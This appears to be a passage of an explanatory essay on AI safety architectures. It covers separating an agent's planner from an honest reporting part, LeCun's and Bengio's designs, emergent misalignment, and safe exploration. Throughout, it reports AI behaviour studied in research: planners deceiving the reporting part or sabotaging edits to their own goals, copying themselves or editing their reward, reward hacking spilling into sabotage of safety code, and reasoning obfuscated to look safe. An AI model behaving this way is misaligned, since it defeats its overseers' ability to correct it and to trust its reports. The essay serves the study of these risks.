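The weakest assumption is that planning and speaking can be kept separate. Songbirds' brains do something similar, but an agent that writes code and emails suppliers does much of its work in words, so someone has to decide which words count as reports. If the speaking part learns about the plan from a planner's summary that omits the fire risk, it will give a false account even if it repeats the summary faithfully. It would need to inspect the planner directly, and Byrnes compares his proposal to a robot that acts while an interpretability tool examines it.

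Someone must also judge whether the agent is honest. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught, and he expects agents to learn to avoid getting caught. A separate signal removes the speaking part's incentive to hide the fire risk, but that part may still learn to say whatever its judges find convincing. Byrnes offers no specific plan for training the speaking part.

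### When the parts work against each other

Byrnes's other example of a stable divided system is himself with a copy of the chess program AlphaZero, whose goals he wouldn't want to change to match his own. But AlphaZero can't plot against him, whereas a capable planner could gain by deceiving or altering an honest speaking part that kept it from getting approval.

The planner may also resist its own training. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares the learning algorithm to a demon that edits the planner's desires to match the rewards it receives. A planner that wants solar panels has a reason to prevent such edits, as does Everitt and colleagues' agent that judges plans by its current reward function. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the editing as soon as it can, unless it has come to want the editing to continue. Instilling that desire seems more promising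 to him than keeping the planner unaware of its situation or protecting the training process with computer security.

Early in training, the agent is too incompetent to undermine the other parts. Later, if all goes well, it understands how it is built and approves of the design. Byrnes calls any gap between these stages the "Fraught Valley". Developers can shorten the gap by making tampering harder and by teaching the agent to accept correction before it learns much about itself. He doubts that any defence would stop a superintelligent adversary, but each obstacle gives developers more time.

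An agent that learns its world model from scratch can't have some of the right motivations from the start. It has no concept of people at first, so developers can't yet make it care about them. They would have to let it learn for a while, then begin teaching it human values as soon as it had the necessary concepts.

### A fixed cost beside a trainable critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an agent that scores each imagined state $s$ with two separate components:

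$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

The intrinsic cost $IC$ contains built-in drives, such as avoiding damage, and learning never changes it. The trainable critic $TC$ predicts future intrinsic costs. To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, uses its world model to predict the resulting states, and adjusts the actions to lower the total cost. The world model is trained to predict accurately, so the agent can't reduce its costs by training the model to predict unrealistically low-cost states.

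This design separates prediction from the objective but leaves exploration and the task combined. LeCun's examples of built-in drives include curiosity about new situations, a full energy supply and empathy with people nearby. Designers would still have to balance these drives against one another.

Byrnes objects to judging plans by a learned critic because the critic can be wrong in new situations, which clever plans tend to create. Training normally corrects the critic after a bad plan, but if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or edit its reward function, the correction comes too late.

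LeCun's agent is less exposed to this problem because it can apply its fixed cost to every state it imagines, while the agents Byrnes describes can't check a hypothetical plan against the true reward. But if LeCun's agent looks five steps ahead and a plan causes damage at step eight, only the critic's estimate can account for it. The fixed cost also needs inputs whose meaning stays the same. If its inputs are features the agent has learned, further learning could change what those features represent, and so change what the cost measures.

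Byrnes describes a related arrangement that he thinks animals use. Several separately trained forecasts, such as how likely a plan is to lead to a large meal, feed into a simple function that computes how desirable the plan is. A likely meal makes a plan more desirable when the animal is hungry and less desirable when it is full. An AI developer could similarly change an agent's priorities immediately, without retraining the forecasts, though the forecasts would still have to be accurate.

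V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, tests part of LeCun's proposal. Researchers used it to control robot arms by choosing actions whose predicted results resembled a picture of the goal. The objective was to minimize the distance from that picture, so the experiment provides little evidence about built-in drives or a critic that predicts them.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

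In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence, can act only by giving probabilities, and is meant to have no goals to protect. Its world model generates possible explanations of its data, and its inference machine uses those explanations to assign probabilities to answers.

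A system has a goal in their sense if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but one that counts errors on one class twice as heavily does.

Training on human text could also introduce goals, because a system that imitates people may imitate their motives. Scientist AI would therefore treat "this drug is safe" as something a person wrote, and estimate the probability of each explanation for it, such as that the drug is safe or that the writer is selling it. Byrnes similarly suggests that the speaking part might need to be built in an entirely different way.

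*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule called consequence-invariant training. Training may penalise the predictor for departing from the probabilities that the existing data support, but never for what happens after someone reads its predictions. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. The results of past predictions may still enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

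One way to build this into training is to divide the loss:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor and $D$ is the fixed dataset. The beliefs that explain the data, $Q_{\text{past}}$, are trained only on $D$. Forecasts about the future use those beliefs, but the stop-gradient sg prevents forecast errors from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues haven't shown that this division satisfies their formal rule.

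Their main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective and weighted by how likely they are before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

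These numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because hiding a harmful plan takes many coordinated errors, and they expect training not to favour them because it never rewards predictors for their effects on the world. But training could favour them by accident, for instance if the features that help a network predict schemers also make it more likely to scheme.

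Consequence-invariance also has gaps. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that follows the rule can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because by symmetry it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it could still hold the number at 0. The rule is also hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. And a company that kept funding whichever predictor its customers liked best would reintroduce selection based on the consequences of forecasts.

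Much of the system doesn't exist yet. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories in specific fields. In 2026, they had listed requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but still had no finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs it can't express in words, and that their guarantee doesn't cover misuse or interactions between predictors.

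People can also turn an honest predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal, then has a program carry out the answers. They propose that the predictor estimate the probability of harm and block anything above a threshold, which requires a definition of harm. In 2026, they wrote that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, although their theorem doesn't need a perfect definition.

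### When signals share weights

Two parts with separate rewards can still affect each other if both rewards train the same weights. Suppose one weight determines how strongly the solar-panel system registers the risk of fire, and both the planner and the speaking part rely on it. If the planner's training lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5, the speaking part will also report less risk, even though its own reward still favours accuracy. A stop-gradient would let the planner use the weight without changing it.

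Language models usually share nearly all their weights across tasks, and experiments show that training on one task can affect unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers, such as praise for enslaving humans, about 20% of the time. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter too.

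Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found similar spillover from reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

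Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and rewarding only the answers can also change that reasoning. Suppose a grader sees only the answers, and accepts 90% of those that follow innocent-looking reasoning but 60% of those that follow reasoning that openly mentions a shortcut. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, and the model uses each kind of reasoning half the time, the average reward is 0.75. The advantage, meaning the reward relative to this average, is 0.15 for innocent-looking reasoning and −0.15 for open reasoning, so training makes open reasoning rarer even though the grader never reads it.

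*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect and found that models trained to make their answers look safe may learn to make their reasoning look safe too. Its remedies, such as using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, improved the balance between readable reasoning and task performance. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

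### Wrong objectives and real accidents

Separating the training signals doesn't correct a wrong task reward. A second policy trained only on the task reward may optimize the wrong objective more efficiently, because no exploration bonus diverts it. If the part of the agent that speaks is honest, it could at least tell people what the agent was doing, provided they knew what to ask.

Separating the training signals does not make exploration safe. Even if the designer keeps only the careful task policy, the exploration policy still acts in the world while it gathers data. If each episode independently carries a 0.1% risk of an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 episodes is about 63%.

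Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result for agents that never stop exploring. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected return eventually approaches the best return still possible from its current position:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

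Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before time $t$, and the equation must hold with probability 1. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could there.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to find any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to destroy itself.

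In the proof, an agent has tried something dangerous ten times and then stopped. In another possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but an eleventh try would bring maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, so it must try again to be optimal in both. The same argument applies after every later try. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

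The result doesn't depend on an exploration bonus. An explorer with its own policy would face the same danger if it kept trying everything. The theorem doesn't apply to training that ends after a fixed period, though such training can still cause accidents. In a video game, the agent can recover because the game restarts. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, a property called ergodicity.

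An agent that weighs risks by its beliefs may sensibly stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. At the start there is a 25% chance that the risky action already gives 1, and trying it once raises the agent's average discounted reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the risky action will always give 0. Trying it again would bring an average of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better by staying with the safe action.

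Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behaviour. Information gain therefore determines who acts and is never part of the reward. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor falls to 0, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. They also prove that Mentee does at least as well as the mentor in the long run. The proofs assume that Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that how far ahead it plans doesn't keep growing. The full calculation is too large to carry out, so practical versions must approximate it.

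An approximation of Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid with rewards, walls and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

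This approach requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster in question. Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent explore and have the mentor block dangerous actions, if the mentor can recognise them in time. But a mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, and they might not recognise the danger if the agent tried it. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still destroy itself by wrongly concluding from past experience that something unfamiliar is safe.
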